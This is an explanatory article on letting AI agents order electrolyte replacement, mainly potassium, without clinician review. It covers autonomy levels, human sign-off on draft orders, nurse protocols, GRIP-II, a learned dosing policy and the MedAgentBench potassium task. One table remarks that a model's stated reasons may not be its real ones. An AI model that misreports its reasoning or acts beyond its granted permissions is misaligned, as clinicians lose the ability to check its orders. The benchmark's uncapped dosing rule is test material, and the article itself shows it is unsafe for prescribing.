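# Clinical tasks carried out by AI agents without human review, with electrolyte correction as the main example

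## What would it mean for an AI agent to correct electrolytes on its own?

Electrolytes are minerals, such as potassium, sodium, magnesium and phosphate, that carry an electric charge when dissolved in blood and other body fluids. Nerves, muscles and the heart depend on them. Hospitals measure them routinely, and when a level is low, a clinician will often order a supplement, which is called electrolyte replacement. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can call software tools, could in principle read the result in the hospital's records, decide whether the patient needs treatment, and place the order. Potassium replacement is a good test of whether AI agents can safely carry out clinical tasks like this without a clinician checking the result or the order, because it comes up every day and looks like simple rule-following, but a wrong dose can stop the patient's heart.

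### Potassium, and two ways to get it wrong

Unbound Medicine's *Hypokalemia*, a clinical reference entry, gives the normal range for potassium in the blood as 3.5 to 5 mEq/L. American hospitals order potassium in milliequivalents (mEq), and one milliequivalent of potassium equals one millimole (mmol). A level below the normal range is called hypokalemia, and a level above it is called hyperkalemia. Clinicians usually call hypokalemia mild between 3 and 3.5 mEq/L, moderate between 2.5 and 3, and severe below 2.5.

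Hypokalemia, or low blood potassium, occurs in fewer than 1% of healthy people but in up to 20% of hospital patients and 40% of people taking diuretics, the drugs that make the kidneys pass more water and salt, according to *Electrolytes* (2017), a review for family doctors. Hospital patients have it more often mostly because of the illnesses that brought them in and the treatments they receive. StatPearls, an online reference for clinicians, lists vomiting, diarrhea and diuretics among the causes of potassium loss. Insulin and some inhaled asthma drugs instead move potassium out of the blood and into the cells. Eating too little rarely causes hypokalemia by itself, since the kidneys can retain potassium, but it makes the other causes worse.

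Treatment for low potassium depends on whether the body has lost potassium or the potassium has moved into the cells. Only about 2% of the body's potassium lies outside the cells (*Clinical perspectives on the rationale for potassium supplementation*, 2015), so a blood test samples a very small part of the total. StatPearls gives a rule of thumb that each fall of 0.3 mmol/L in the blood corresponds to roughly 100 mmol missing from the body. By that rule, a patient at 3.1 mmol/L is short of about 130 mmol. But if the potassium has only moved into the cells, the patient may be short of almost none, and it will return to the blood when the cause passes. A full replacement dose, added to the returning potassium, then raises the level too high. The same lab value can therefore call for quite different doses, and the value alone is not enough to determine which situation the patient is in.

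Untreated low potassium (hypokalemia) often causes no noticeable symptoms. According to StatPearls, symptoms usually appear only below about 3 mmol/L, unless the level fell suddenly or the patient has a disease that low potassium aggravates. Lower levels can cause muscle weakness, paralysis that can reach the breathing muscles, and disturbed heart rhythms that can end in cardiac arrest. The risk of rhythm disturbances is highest in older patients, people with heart disease and people taking digoxin, a heart drug that low potassium makes more toxic. The meta-analysis *Potassium levels and the risk of all-cause and cardiovascular mortality* found that among patients with cardiovascular disease, those with hypokalemia had a 65% higher risk of dying in hospital than those with normal levels. Sicker patients also tend to have lower potassium, so the low level may not have caused all of those deaths.

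Too much potassium is also dangerous for the heart, and infusing it rapidly into a vein can itself cause cardiac arrest. Slower overshoots are common. Crop, Hoorn and colleagues (2007), in *Hypokalaemia and subsequent hyperkalaemia in hospitalized patients*, found that one in six hospital patients with low potassium went on to develop high potassium. Bachmann, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Electrolyte disorders in the critically ill*, looked back at adults' first four days in a Swiss intensive care unit. Of 365 patients with hypokalemia, 238 (65.2%) reached a normal level, 38 (10.4%) never did, and 89 (24.4%) overshot into hyperkalemia. In mild and moderate cases, each additional 10 mmol of potassium was associated with roughly 18% higher odds of overshooting. The team suggested rechecking blood potassium after about 20 mmol in milder cases and 40 mmol in more severe ones. They counted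 only intravenous doses, and they note that nobody knows whether such overshooting affects patient outcomes. These results come from ordinary care with clinicians making the decisions, so they are the baseline for any claim about what an agent does badly.

The target is narrower than the normal range might suggest. *Impact of plasma potassium normalization on short-term mortality in patients with hypertension* followed 8,976 people whose potassium had been 3.7 or lower and grouped them by their next measurement. Compared with people who then measured 3.8 to 4.0, those still below 3.0 had 2.4 times the risk of death over the following 60 days. The increase in risk was almost as large for those who measured 4.7 to 5.0, although a laboratory would report that level as normal. This too is an association, and the high readings may partly reflect failing kidneys.

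It is also unclear how much routine potassium replacement helps in mild cases, which are the most common. Harkness, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Correcting Hypokalemia in Hospitalized Patients Does Not Decrease Risk of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, studied patients on heart monitors who had no acute coronary disease or history of rhythm problems. Patients whose potassium returned to 3.5 within a day had no lower risk of arrhythmia than those whose potassium did not. Wongtanasarasin and Meelarp (2023), in *Replacing Potassium in the Emergency Department May Not Decrease the Hospital Mortality*, found a similar result for deaths among emergency patients with potassium between 3.0 and 3.4. Both studies were retrospective and excluded the patients most at risk from low potassium, so they hardly justify ignoring it. But they make it harder to assume that an agent saves lives by promptly treating every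 mild case.

### One result, from blood draw to repeat test

A patient admitted to a general ward with heart failure takes furosemide, a diuretic. Early in the morning, a nurse or phlebotomist checks the patient's identity and draws blood. In the laboratory, an analyzer measures the sample and staff look for signs of a spoiled specimen, such as burst red cells, which leak potassium and can make a low level look normal. The lab then releases a potassium of 3.1 to the patient's record and flags it as abnormal. Laboratories phone the ward about dangerously abnormal values, but 3.1 would not usually prompt a call, so clinicians usually see the result only when they open the record.

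The person who responds to a low potassium result is typically a resident doctor working through the morning's results. In about half a minute, the doctor considers whether 3.1 fits with yesterday's value, whether furosemide is enough to explain it or the patient has been vomiting overnight, whether the kidneys can get rid of any excess, and whether there is already potassium in the drip. Magnesium needs checking too, because potassium replacement alone may fail while magnesium is low, according to StatPearls. Some of this information is in the record, but some is in the doctor's memory of the patient or in a remark from the night nurse that nobody wrote down.

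The doctor then writes the order. For mild to moderate cases, StatPearls recommends 60 to 80 mmol of potassium a day by mouth, so the order might be 40 mEq now and 40 mEq in the evening. Severe or symptomatic cases need faster correction, with 40 mmol every three to four hours for three doses. When potassium is given into a vein, the main hazard is giving it too fast. A rate above 10 mmol an hour through an ordinary peripheral line usually causes pain and inflames the vein, and a rate above 20 mmol an hour risks causing hyperkalemia.

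Clinical reviews disagree on how to treat low potassium. *Electrolytes* calls any level under 3.0 severe and advises intravenous potassium with heart monitoring. *Potassium Disorders* prefers oral potassium for anyone above 2.5 whose gut works, provided nothing else makes the case urgent. A patient at 2.8 with no symptoms would therefore get a drip under the first review and tablets under the second. A doctor chooses by judgment or local habit, but the hospital would have to put its choice in writing before an agent could act alone.

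A pharmacist usually then checks the dose, the route, the patient's kidney function and their other drugs, some of which also raise potassium. A nurse confirms the patient's identity, checks whether they can swallow, and gives the dose. Later someone draws blood again, within two to four hours if the correction is rapid, and the sequence starts over.

Without a doctor's review, no human would interpret the result in light of the patient or sign the order. The identity check at the blood draw, the laboratory's inspection of the sample, the pharmacist's check and the nurse at the bedside would remain. These probably give good protection against a grossly wrong dose, but the pharmacist and the nurse can only act on an order that exists. If the agent overlooks the 3.1 and orders nothing, the omission could go unnoticed until the next blood test, which the agent would also read. The remaining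 checks also depend to some extent on the doctor's review. A pharmacist who sees a slightly odd dose may reasonably suppose that the prescriber knew something about the patient. That supposition is much weaker when the prescriber is an agent, and pharmacists would have to learn to drop it.

### What the agent would read and write

The electronic health record (EHR) is the hospital system that holds results, notes, medication lists and orders. Clinicians use it on a screen, and software can connect to it through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and interface for exchanging health data. In FHIR, each result or order is a structured record with named fields. An agent connected this way is different in kind from a chatbot that answers medical questions. "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things," the Stanford physician Jonathan Chen said in *Stanford Develops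 Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

Definitions of a clinical agent vary. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) defines one as software that continuously takes in patient data, reasons about it under uncertainty, plans and carries out actions within permitted limits, and learns from the results. Replacing potassium does not require all of this. An agent would already be doing the doctor's part of the work described above if it ran whenever a new result arrived, looked up a few facts, and either placed an order or decided not to, even if it never learned from the results.

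Such an agent works by sending requests. In plain words, a read request would be "for this patient, return every blood potassium result from the last 48 hours, newest first." The EHR returns the value (3.1), the unit, the time of the draw, and whether the result is final. Before acting, the agent also needs to read the patient's kidney function, magnesium, current medications and any potassium already on order, and probably the recent notes. It can't take into account information that it doesn't request or that nobody entered in the record.

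A write request adds something to the record. To correct low potassium, the agent would send a request such as *create a medication order for this patient: potassium chloride, 40 mEq, by mouth, now and again at 18:00; reason, potassium 3.1; status, active*. It would order the repeat blood test in a second request. If the agent omits that request, the dose may be correct, but there will be no test to check whether it worked.

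A FHIR medication order can have the status "draft" as well as "active", and a hospital can set up its EHR so that an agent may create only drafts, which wait for a clinician's signature. The model, the data it reads, its reasoning and the dose it chooses can be the same in both cases. Whether a clinician must sign the order before it takes effect depends on the permissions the hospital gives the agent.

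### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, makes the same point about AI agents in general. It treats autonomy as something designers choose separately from capability, so a very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action. For medicine, Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the patient with a potassium of 3.1.

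| Level | Name | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the result beside earlier values, kidney function and magnesium |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend 40 mEq by mouth, twice; the doctor writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the complete order, which takes effect once a clinician approves it for this patient |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Place the order itself, within limits the hospital has fixed in advance |
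| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's potassium over days, adapting the treatment plan as results come in |

Liu and Liu sort systems mainly by who has the authority to execute an action and whether a human authorizes it in the particular case. They assign a level to one task and one action within one workflow, never to a whole product. The same agent could therefore work at A3 for potassium tablets in patients with healthy kidneys, at A2 for anything given intravenously, and at A1 for patients on dialysis. This approach seems right, and it is easy to forget in arguments about whether "AI" should prescribe.

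Unlike a system at A1, a system at A2 prepares actions that a computer can carry out, and a human must give "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" before each one is released. At A3, that requirement no longer applies. A doctor who quickly clicks to approve forty potassium orders without opening any of the charts has explicitly approved each one, but arguably without being informed. A ward where this happens operates at A2 on paper, but its patients get something closer to A3, without any of the limits that A3 is supposed to carry.

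The hard questions about autonomous care begin at A3. Up to A2, a clinician can catch the software's mistakes before they reach the patient. At A3, the software acts under a policy the hospital has approved, without anyone approving the dose for the individual patient. Nurses and pharmacists already adjust some treatments this way, under standing protocols signed off by doctors. That precedent doesn't settle whether a language model should do the same, and few hospitals appear to have tried it. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes healthcare agents as working under near-total human oversight in practice, whatever their marketing implies, and attributes this to safety, regulation and liability. A4 raises further problems because a system that adapts its own plan is harder to test in advance, but a hospital has no reason to consider A4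 unless it can justify A3.

Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. They propose that any hospital going beyond those levels should write a safety case, a structured argument that links the authority it grants the agent to evidence from its own setting.

### Why delegate, and why hesitate

One argument for letting an agent act alone is that it would save clinicians work. Kameron Black, a Stanford physician who studies clinical agents, told Stanford HAI that they might take on basic clinical "housekeeping" sooner than people had expected, and the same article cites an estimated worldwide shortage of more than 10 million health workers by 2030. A system that only advises may save little time. Thongprayoon and colleagues argue that tools can even add to the workload if clinicians must interpret the output and carry out each step by hand, and an order that needs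 a signature still interrupts somebody. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support humans on the rest, which would leave clinicians more attention for the patients who need it. An agent could also act sooner. A result that arrives at six may wait until rounds at nine, while an agent could respond within a minute. The benefit of that speed depends on the patient. StatPearls describes replacement for mild hypokalemia as often not urgent, so a three-hour wait matters little. Delay matters most in severe cases, but in those the lab is likely to phone, the potassium may have to be given intravenously, and a hospital would be least willing to remove the doctor. For the cases that are safest to hand over, the argument therefore depends much more on saving labor than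 on treating patients sooner.

One reason for caution is that nobody can take back a dose once it is in the bloodstream. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, holds that drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing them autonomously are different levels of agency, and that oversight does the most good before a high-consequence action rather than as a nominal check at the end. An agent's errors may also reach more patients than a tired resident's misreading of one chart, because an agent that misunderstands how a hospital records kidney function could repeat the mistake on every ward until someone notices the pattern. Black himself wants to know how often agents err, and in what ways, before anyone uses them on patients. The American Medical Association took a similar position in its nonbinding framework of October 2026. Its central principle, which Kallur quotes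 in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." In the interviews behind *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a nurse expected automatic coordination of next steps to remove a lot of organizational work, but would still want to know what the system had done. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not settle how oversight should change as autonomy grows, or who is accountable when an AI-supported action contributes to a patient's harm.

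## What already adjusts treatment without a doctor approving each step?

Nurses in many intensive care units replace potassium without asking a doctor about each dose. They follow a standing protocol, written rules that the hospital's doctors and pharmacists approve in advance. Pharmacists adjust blood thinners and some antibiotics under similar agreements, and many people with type 1 diabetes wear a pump that automatically changes their insulin dose every few minutes. Utah has also recently begun to let an AI system renew some prescriptions. So medicine already has working examples of something close to bounded delegated action (A3). With a nurse-run protocol, however, a trained person still sees the patient before each dose.

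### How a nurse-run protocol works

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Nurse-Managed Electrolyte Protocol* (2024), for example, takes effect when a doctor or other provider orders it for a particular patient. The nurse then compares each potassium result with a table, enters the matching order and gives the dose.

| Potassium (mEq/L) | Dose | Repeat test | Call the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
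| 4.0 or above | None | None | No |
| 3.3 to 3.9 | 40 mEq by mouth or feeding tube, or into a vein if neither is possible | Not required | No |
| 3.0 to 3.2 | 60 mEq, by the same routes | Next morning | No |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | 80 mEq into a vein | Right after the dose and next morning | Immediately |
| Below 2.6 | 100 mEq into a vein | Right after the dose and next morning | Immediately |

Intravenous potassium runs at 10 mEq an hour through an ordinary line, or 20 through a central line (one that ends in a large vein) with heart monitoring. An 80 mEq dose takes four to eight hours, so a doctor the nurse calls at the start can still stop most of it. The nurse also has to call if two doses don't raise the potassium level to 4.0.

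Much of the protocol's safety comes from excluding certain patients. Vanderbilt excludes anyone who weighs less than 40 kg, is on dialysis, or has kidney function below 20 mL/min, about a fifth of normal. It also excludes patients with new crush injuries, new electrical burns or tumor lysis syndrome, because in all three, damaged or dying cells release potassium into the blood. Kidney function can worsen after these checks, so Houston Methodist's *ICU Electrolyte Protocol with NORMAL Magnesium Replacement* (2021) ends if creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, rises by 0.5 mg/dL or more, or if urine output falls below 30 mL an hour. Under Augusta University's *Adult Critical and Intermediate Care Electrolyte Replacement Protocol*, the nurse notifies the prescriber if two rounds of replacement in 24 hours have not corrected the deficiency.

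The heart failure patient with a potassium of 3.1 would get 60 mEq under Vanderbilt's table, less than the 80 mEq a doctor might order over the day. But that patient is on a general ward, and the protocol covers only intensive care and a few other named units.

Nurses also fill small gaps in the rules without anyone noticing. In Vanderbilt's dose table, a level of 2.9 requires an immediate call, but in the list of reasons to call at the end of the same document, the trigger is a level below 2.9. A nurse with a result of exactly 2.9 would probably call, whereas software would follow whichever line the programmer had copied.

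### What happened when hospitals introduced them

Hijazi and Al-Ansari (2005), in *Protocol-driven vs. physician-driven electrolyte replacement in adult critically ill patients*, compared two months in a 14-bed intensive care unit in Riyadh. Doctors ordered every replacement in the first month (43 admissions), and nurses used a protocol in the second (44 admissions). The average time from a low potassium result to the start of treatment fell from 161 minutes to 19. Staff missed nine needed potassium doses in the first month and two in the second, out of roughly 50 episodes of low potassium in each. No patient's potassium went too high.

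The protocol was faster, but it did not correct potassium any better. Levels were still low after treatment 15 times in the nurses' month and 13 times in the doctors' month, probably because the protocol's average dose was smaller (24.5 mmol against 31.6). The comparison also favored the nurses, because Hijazi and Al-Ansari excluded 11 of the 44 patients in the nurses' month, under criteria that included poor kidney function and disturbed heart rhythm, but nobody from the doctors' month. The remaining 33 patients are too few to show much about rare harms.

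Later studies also found faster treatment. *Effects of Electrolyte Replacement Protocol Implementation in a Medical Intensive Care Unit* (Pearson, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) found that the median time from an abnormal potassium result to a dose fell from 180 minutes to 98 in an 18-bed military unit. Doctors saved a modest but useful 4.4 minutes per patient per day, which would come to about 80 minutes a day if every bed were full.

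The effect on potassium levels was smaller. *Evaluation of an Electrolyte Repletion Protocol for Cardiac Surgery Intensive Care Patients* (Couture, Létourneau and colleagues, 2013) compared 312 patients from before a protocol with 315 from after it. The share whose morning potassium was always in range rose from 56.8% to 66.1%, and high readings did not become more common. Heart rhythms did not improve, with atrial fibrillation in 43.9% of patients before the protocol and 45.4% after it.

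Staff often depart from the rules. In Couture's study, they did the required repeat test on time after only 228 of 460 potassium doses. Kanji and Jung (2009) studied 63 intensive care patients before and after a paper protocol was introduced. *An integrative review of potassium replacement protocol use in critical care* (O'Neill and Bloomer, 2023) reports that patients in that study missed 15% of the indicated doses before the protocol and 16% after it. In another study in the same review, nurses gave the wrong potassium dose 20% of the time. In a 2026 audit by England and colleagues, whose abstract is reproduced in IVTeam's *Intravenous electrolyte replacement for critically ill oncology patients*, nurses at an American cancer center followed the rules for 78.5% of doses. In most of the other cases, they gave a lower dose than the rules required or the wrong salt.

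Some of these departures are mistakes that software could prevent, such as forgetting to request a repeat test, although someone would still have to draw the blood. Others may have been good judgment. For example, a nurse may have given less potassium than the table requires because the patient was barely passing urine. The adherence figures don't separate the two, so an agent that followed the table every time would not necessarily be safer.

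Poor kidney function is the most important exclusion, because the kidneys remove excess potassium. *Safety of a Nurse-Driven Standardized Potassium Replacement Protocol in Critically Ill Patients* (Conley, Rich and Montero, 2021) reviewed 145 patients who had received standard intravenous doses, 46 of whom had creatinine above 2 mg/dL. Five of the 145 developed high potassium, none needed treatment for it, and the rate did not differ significantly between patients with better and worse kidney function. The paper concluded that the protocol is safe in patients with poor kidney function who are not on dialysis. That conclusion seems too confident for 46 patients, especially since the hospital required a doctor's order when creatinine was above 2, so a doctor had presumably judged each of them fit for the dose.

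O'Neill and Bloomer's review covers ten studies with 14,480 patients in total. Eight were retrospective and none was a randomized trial. There is fairly good evidence that protocols speed up replacement, weaker evidence that they improve blood levels, and almost no evidence that they help patients live longer or have fewer arrhythmias.

A protocol can also give patients treatment they don't need. Vanderbilt's table gives 40 mEq to a patient at 3.8, which is within the normal range. *Behavioural patterns of electrolyte repletion in intensive care units* says replacement is often driven by a perceived need to reach a "normal" value. Habit seems to influence the timing too. *Examination of Electrolyte Replacements in the ICU Utilizing MIMIC-III Dataset* found that orders peaked at around 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., when staff change shifts.

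In *Green-Lyte*, Khashashneh, Kharabsheh and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this overuse at a cancer hospital in Jordan. Doctors still wrote every order, but pharmacists checked whether the electrolyte level was low or the doctor had recorded a reason for treating a normal one. Replacement doses fell from 30.7 to 19.4 per 100 patient-days, and more than half of the drop was in magnesium. An agent trained or instructed to match doctors' usual orders would reproduce the overuse.

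### A program that set the potassium dose

A hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, went further and let software calculate the dose. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* (Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2010) describes the program, GRIP-II. It was a rule engine, software that applies fixed conditions, with no machine learning. After each blood test, it recommended a rate for the patient's potassium pump and a time for the next test. The nurse then set the pump.

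GRIP-II's target was a potassium level between 3.8 and 4.5 mmol/L, or 0.2 lower in patients with failing kidneys. Below the target, it recommended giving potassium at rates from 6 mmol an hour at a level of 3.5 to 20 mmol an hour at 2.0. Above the target, it recommended stopping potassium. Within the target, it recommended the average rate of the previous eight hours, adjusted for how well the kidneys were clearing potassium. The rate settled toward 4 mmol an hour with normal clearance and toward 1 with a quarter of normal clearance. The program prompted the nurse to notify a doctor if potassium was below 2.8 or above 6.0, or if the recommended rate exceeded 12 mmol an hour.

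The team compared 775 patients from before the program with 1,435 from after it. Among tests taken after the first eight hours, the share showing low potassium fell from 2.4% to 1.7%, and the share showing high potassium fell from 7.4% to 4.8%. Although potassium treatment is dangerous, doctors' involvement in decisions about it fell from 1.3 times per patient per day to 0.04, or about once in 25 patient-days. The unit was also tightening blood sugar control at the time, which led to more blood tests and may explain part of the slight improvement in potassium control. The study was too small to detect an effect on deaths.

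The nurses could overrule the program at any time. They followed its recommended rate exactly only 18% of the time in the first week, but more than 95% of the time after five weeks. They may have learned that the program was reliable, or they may have stopped checking. If they had stopped checking, Groningen was already close to A3 for potassium, with nurses simply carrying out the program's decisions.

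### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin pumps adjust doses without a doctor or nurse carrying out each change. In type 1 diabetes the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose), so patients need it supplied throughout the day. An automated system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, an insulin pump, and a control algorithm that uses the sensor's readings to adjust the pump. Engineers call this a closed loop because each reading affects the next dose, which in turn affects the next reading.

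Control-IQ, Tandem's insulin pump algorithm, receives a glucose reading every five minutes and predicts glucose half an hour ahead. It raises the background flow of insulin if the prediction is above 160 mg/dL, lowers it if the prediction is below 112.5, and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, it can add a correction dose, but at most once an hour and only 60% of what the usual formula would give. The patient still has to enter meals into the pump. If the sensor's readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the background rate that the patient and clinician programmed. This fallback is easy to accept because it was the patient's ordinary treatment before automation.

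The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system of this kind, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Before the approval, Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues had followed 124 users for about three months (*Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, 2016). None had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis (a dangerous result of too little insulin), but the study had no comparison group.

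In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) assigned 112 people to Control-IQ, a closed-loop insulin system, and 56 to a sensor and pump without the closed loop. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% of the day in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the other group. Nobody had a severe episode of low glucose, and one person using Control-IQ had ketoacidosis. Regulators authorized Control-IQ the same year. The evidence for the potassium protocols described above is weaker than this.

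Potassium on a general ward is harder to adjust automatically than insulin, mainly because it is measured much less often. A glucose sensor produces 288 readings a day, while a ward patient may have one potassium test. If the insulin algorithm gives slightly too much, the pump cuts back when the next few readings show glucose falling, but after an agent orders too much potassium, the next result may not come for a day. Each automatic change to the insulin flow is also small, while a potassium order is usually 40 mEq or more.

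Insulin errors are also easier to notice and reverse than potassium errors. Low glucose can cause seizures and death, but the sensor sounds an alarm, the patient often feels shaky, and sugar usually starts to help within about 15 minutes. High potassium may cause no symptoms before it disturbs the heart. Once staff detect it, they can give calcium to protect the heart, and insulin and glucose to move potassium into the cells. A potassium tablet acts over hours, which leaves some time to catch an error, but a rapid infusion leaves almost none.

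GRIP-II was more like the insulin pump because its patients had about six tests a day and a continuous infusion that the nurse could turn down. General wards have neither, so an agent's mistakes would go uncorrected longest there, though that is also where it might save doctors the most interruptions.

### A policy learned from old records

Vanderbilt's table and GRIP-II apply rules that clinicians wrote. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* (Prasad, Mandyam and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to learn better rules from data using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward over time. The data came from records of 13,234 visits to three University of Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2015. The team meant the tool to advise clinicians, and it never placed orders.

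They divided each visit into six-hour steps. At each step, 52 features described the patient, including laboratory results, drugs and vital signs, and the possible actions were to give nothing or to give one of several oral and intravenous doses. From the recorded steps, the software estimated a value Q for every action *a* in every patient state *s*:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state ]

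Here *r* is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The software recommends the action with the highest Q. The reward consisted of four penalties. For potassium, the weights were 0.74 for a low level, 0.15 for a high level, 0.07 for the cost of an intravenous dose and 0.04 for the cost of an oral one. Weighting a low level about five times as heavily as a high one is a medical judgment, and other clinicians might choose differently.

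Doctors at the three hospitals had ordered 73% of potassium replacements when the level was already normal or high. The learned policy recommended 61.7% fewer replacements and 75% fewer intravenous doses. When the team applied it to records from a Boston hospital, it again recommended fewer doses and more of them by mouth.

None of this shows that patients would do better under the policy. The records contain only what happened after the doctors' choices. If the policy would have withheld a dose that the doctor gave, nobody knows what the patient's potassium would have been six hours later, and every later step is guesswork too. The team estimated that its policy would earn a higher total reward than the doctors had, but that reward measured blood levels and costs, and left out arrhythmias and deaths. The Boston records have the same limitation, so they show that the policy makes similar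 recommendations elsewhere, but not that the recommendations are good.

The policy was also more likely to recommend potassium when creatinine was high, although high creatinine suggests failing kidneys, the usual reason to withhold potassium. Prasad and colleagues explain that many patients with high creatinine had gone on to dialysis, which removes potassium. The recommendation could be dangerous for a patient whose dialysis stops early or never starts. The team proposed first running the tool silently alongside clinicians, then testing it with a clinician approving each recommendation.

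It is also unclear how much the learning added, because the study did not compare the policy with a simple rule. The policy recommended potassium only when the level was below the normal range. A one-line rule could have done the same, which would have removed the 73% of doses that doctors gave at normal or high levels. Some of those doses were probably justified, for instance in patients losing potassium quickly. The policy may also have chosen better doses for the patients it did treat.

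### Does the task need a language model?

A hospital probably shouldn't use a language model to turn a potassium level into a dose, since a program could manage potassium with a few thresholds in 2010. A rule engine gives the same dose every time it receives the same data. A pharmacist can read every threshold, and a tester can run the program on every combination of potassium level and kidney function before it is used on patients. Language models can vary between runs and get doses wrong, and no one can check their limits by reading them as a pharmacist can with a rule engine.

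| | Rule engine | Learned policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the dose comes from | Thresholds that clinicians wrote | Patterns in past patients' records | The model's training, its instructions and the patient's record |
| Same data entered twice | Same dose | Same dose, once training is over | Possibly a different dose |
| What a hospital can inspect | Every rule | The reward and the recommendations | The instructions, the actions and the model's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
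| Use of written notes | None, unless someone enters the facts in fields | None in the Pennsylvania tool | Can read them directly |
| A likely mistake | Treating a patient its writers did not foresee | Learning a coincidence, as with creatinine | Misreading a note or miscalculating |

The main reason to use a language model is to decide whether the rules apply to a particular patient. Vanderbilt's nurses have to rule out nine contraindications. Ordinary software can check kidney function, and usually dialysis, because the record stores them in fields. But for the first few hours, a new crush injury or early tumor lysis syndrome may appear only in a doctor's note. A note may also be the only record that the patient vomited the last dose, can't swallow, or will start dialysis this afternoon. In the Jordanian project, doctors who treated a normal level wrote their reasons as comments in the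 order, which a rule engine could store but not assess.

Hospitals already store inpatient prescriptions as coded entries, so a rule engine can check for drugs that raise potassium without a language model. A language model might help when the coded list is out of date, for example if a note records that the patient has been taking potassium tablets from home.

A hospital could combine the two, with the language model reading the notes and a rule engine calculating the dose. The model could hold an order and call a clinician, but not raise a dose or override an exclusion. If it misread a note and held an order wrongly, the patient would wait longer and someone would get an unnecessary call, which usually does little harm in mild hypokalemia. If it missed a crush injury, the rule engine would go ahead with the standard dose. A nurse working from Vanderbilt's protocol also screens for crush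 injuries, and can see the patient. To justify removing that check, the hospital would have to compare the combined system with a rule engine supervised by a nurse, which is much harder to beat than a busy doctor working alone.

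## How well do agents place orders in test patient records?

Researchers can test clinical agents on copies of patient records, where a wrong order harms nobody. One such test, MedAgentBench, includes potassium replacement, and scores on the test rose from about 70% to 98% in roughly a year. But very few of its tasks require a drug order, and an agent that never ordered potassium would still get most of the potassium tasks right. The best agent tested in spring 2026 completed fewer than half of a set of longer tasks taken from real consultations.

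### How MedAgentBench works

A Stanford team released MedAgentBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems), in January 2025. It runs in a simulated EHR with about 785,000 records for 100 patients, which are de-identified copies with altered dates. Physicians wrote the 300 tasks, which fall into ten families. Tasks in the same family share a template but involve different patients. Some families only require the agent to look something up. Others require it to average a patient's recent readings, or to find the last HbA1c result (a measure of blood sugar over the past few months) and order a new test if that result is more than a year old.

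In the potassium tasks, the agent is asked to check a patient's latest potassium level. If the level is low, the agent should order replacement according to a dosing rule and a blood test for 8 the next morning. It has at most eight rounds, and in each one it can send a read request, send a write request, or finish. It has nine FHIR functions to choose from. For a patient with low potassium, four rounds are enough, one each to read the level, order the drug, order the blood test, and finish. Grading software then compares the agent's answer with a reference answer or checks its write requests against rules for that task. The agent gets one attempt at each task, and its success rate is the share of tasks it gets right.

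The dosing rule is 10 mEq of oral potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below 3.5. Written as a formula:

dose in mEq = 100 × (3.5 − potassium level)

The heart failure patient's level of 3.1 is 0.4 below the threshold, so the dose is 40 mEq. At 2.0, the same rule gives 150 mEq in one order because it has no upper limit. The table compares this rule with Vanderbilt's nurse protocol.

| Potassium (mEq/L) | MedAgentBench's rule | Vanderbilt's protocol |
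|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | Nothing | 40 mEq by mouth |
| 3.4 | 10 mEq by mouth | 40 mEq by mouth |
| 3.1 | 40 mEq by mouth | 60 mEq by mouth |
| 2.7 | 80 mEq by mouth | 80 mEq into a vein; call the provider immediately |
| 2.0 | 150 mEq by mouth | 100 mEq into a vein; call the provider immediately |

The total of 150 mEq is plausible, since by the StatPearls rule of thumb a patient with a potassium level of 2.0 may be short of about 500 mmol. But the StatPearls schedule for severe cases gives 120 mmol in three doses, hours apart. A patient at that level is also in danger of cardiac arrest and needs a doctor. An agent that orders all 150 mEq at once and alerts nobody has still followed the MedAgentBench rule correctly.

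The instruction also omits checks of kidney function, magnesium, and existing potassium orders. An agent following it would still order 40 mEq for a dialysis patient with a potassium of 3.1, whereas Vanderbilt's nurses would have excluded that patient. These omissions are acceptable in a test of whether an agent can follow an instruction, but even a perfect score would be weak evidence that the agent can prescribe safely.

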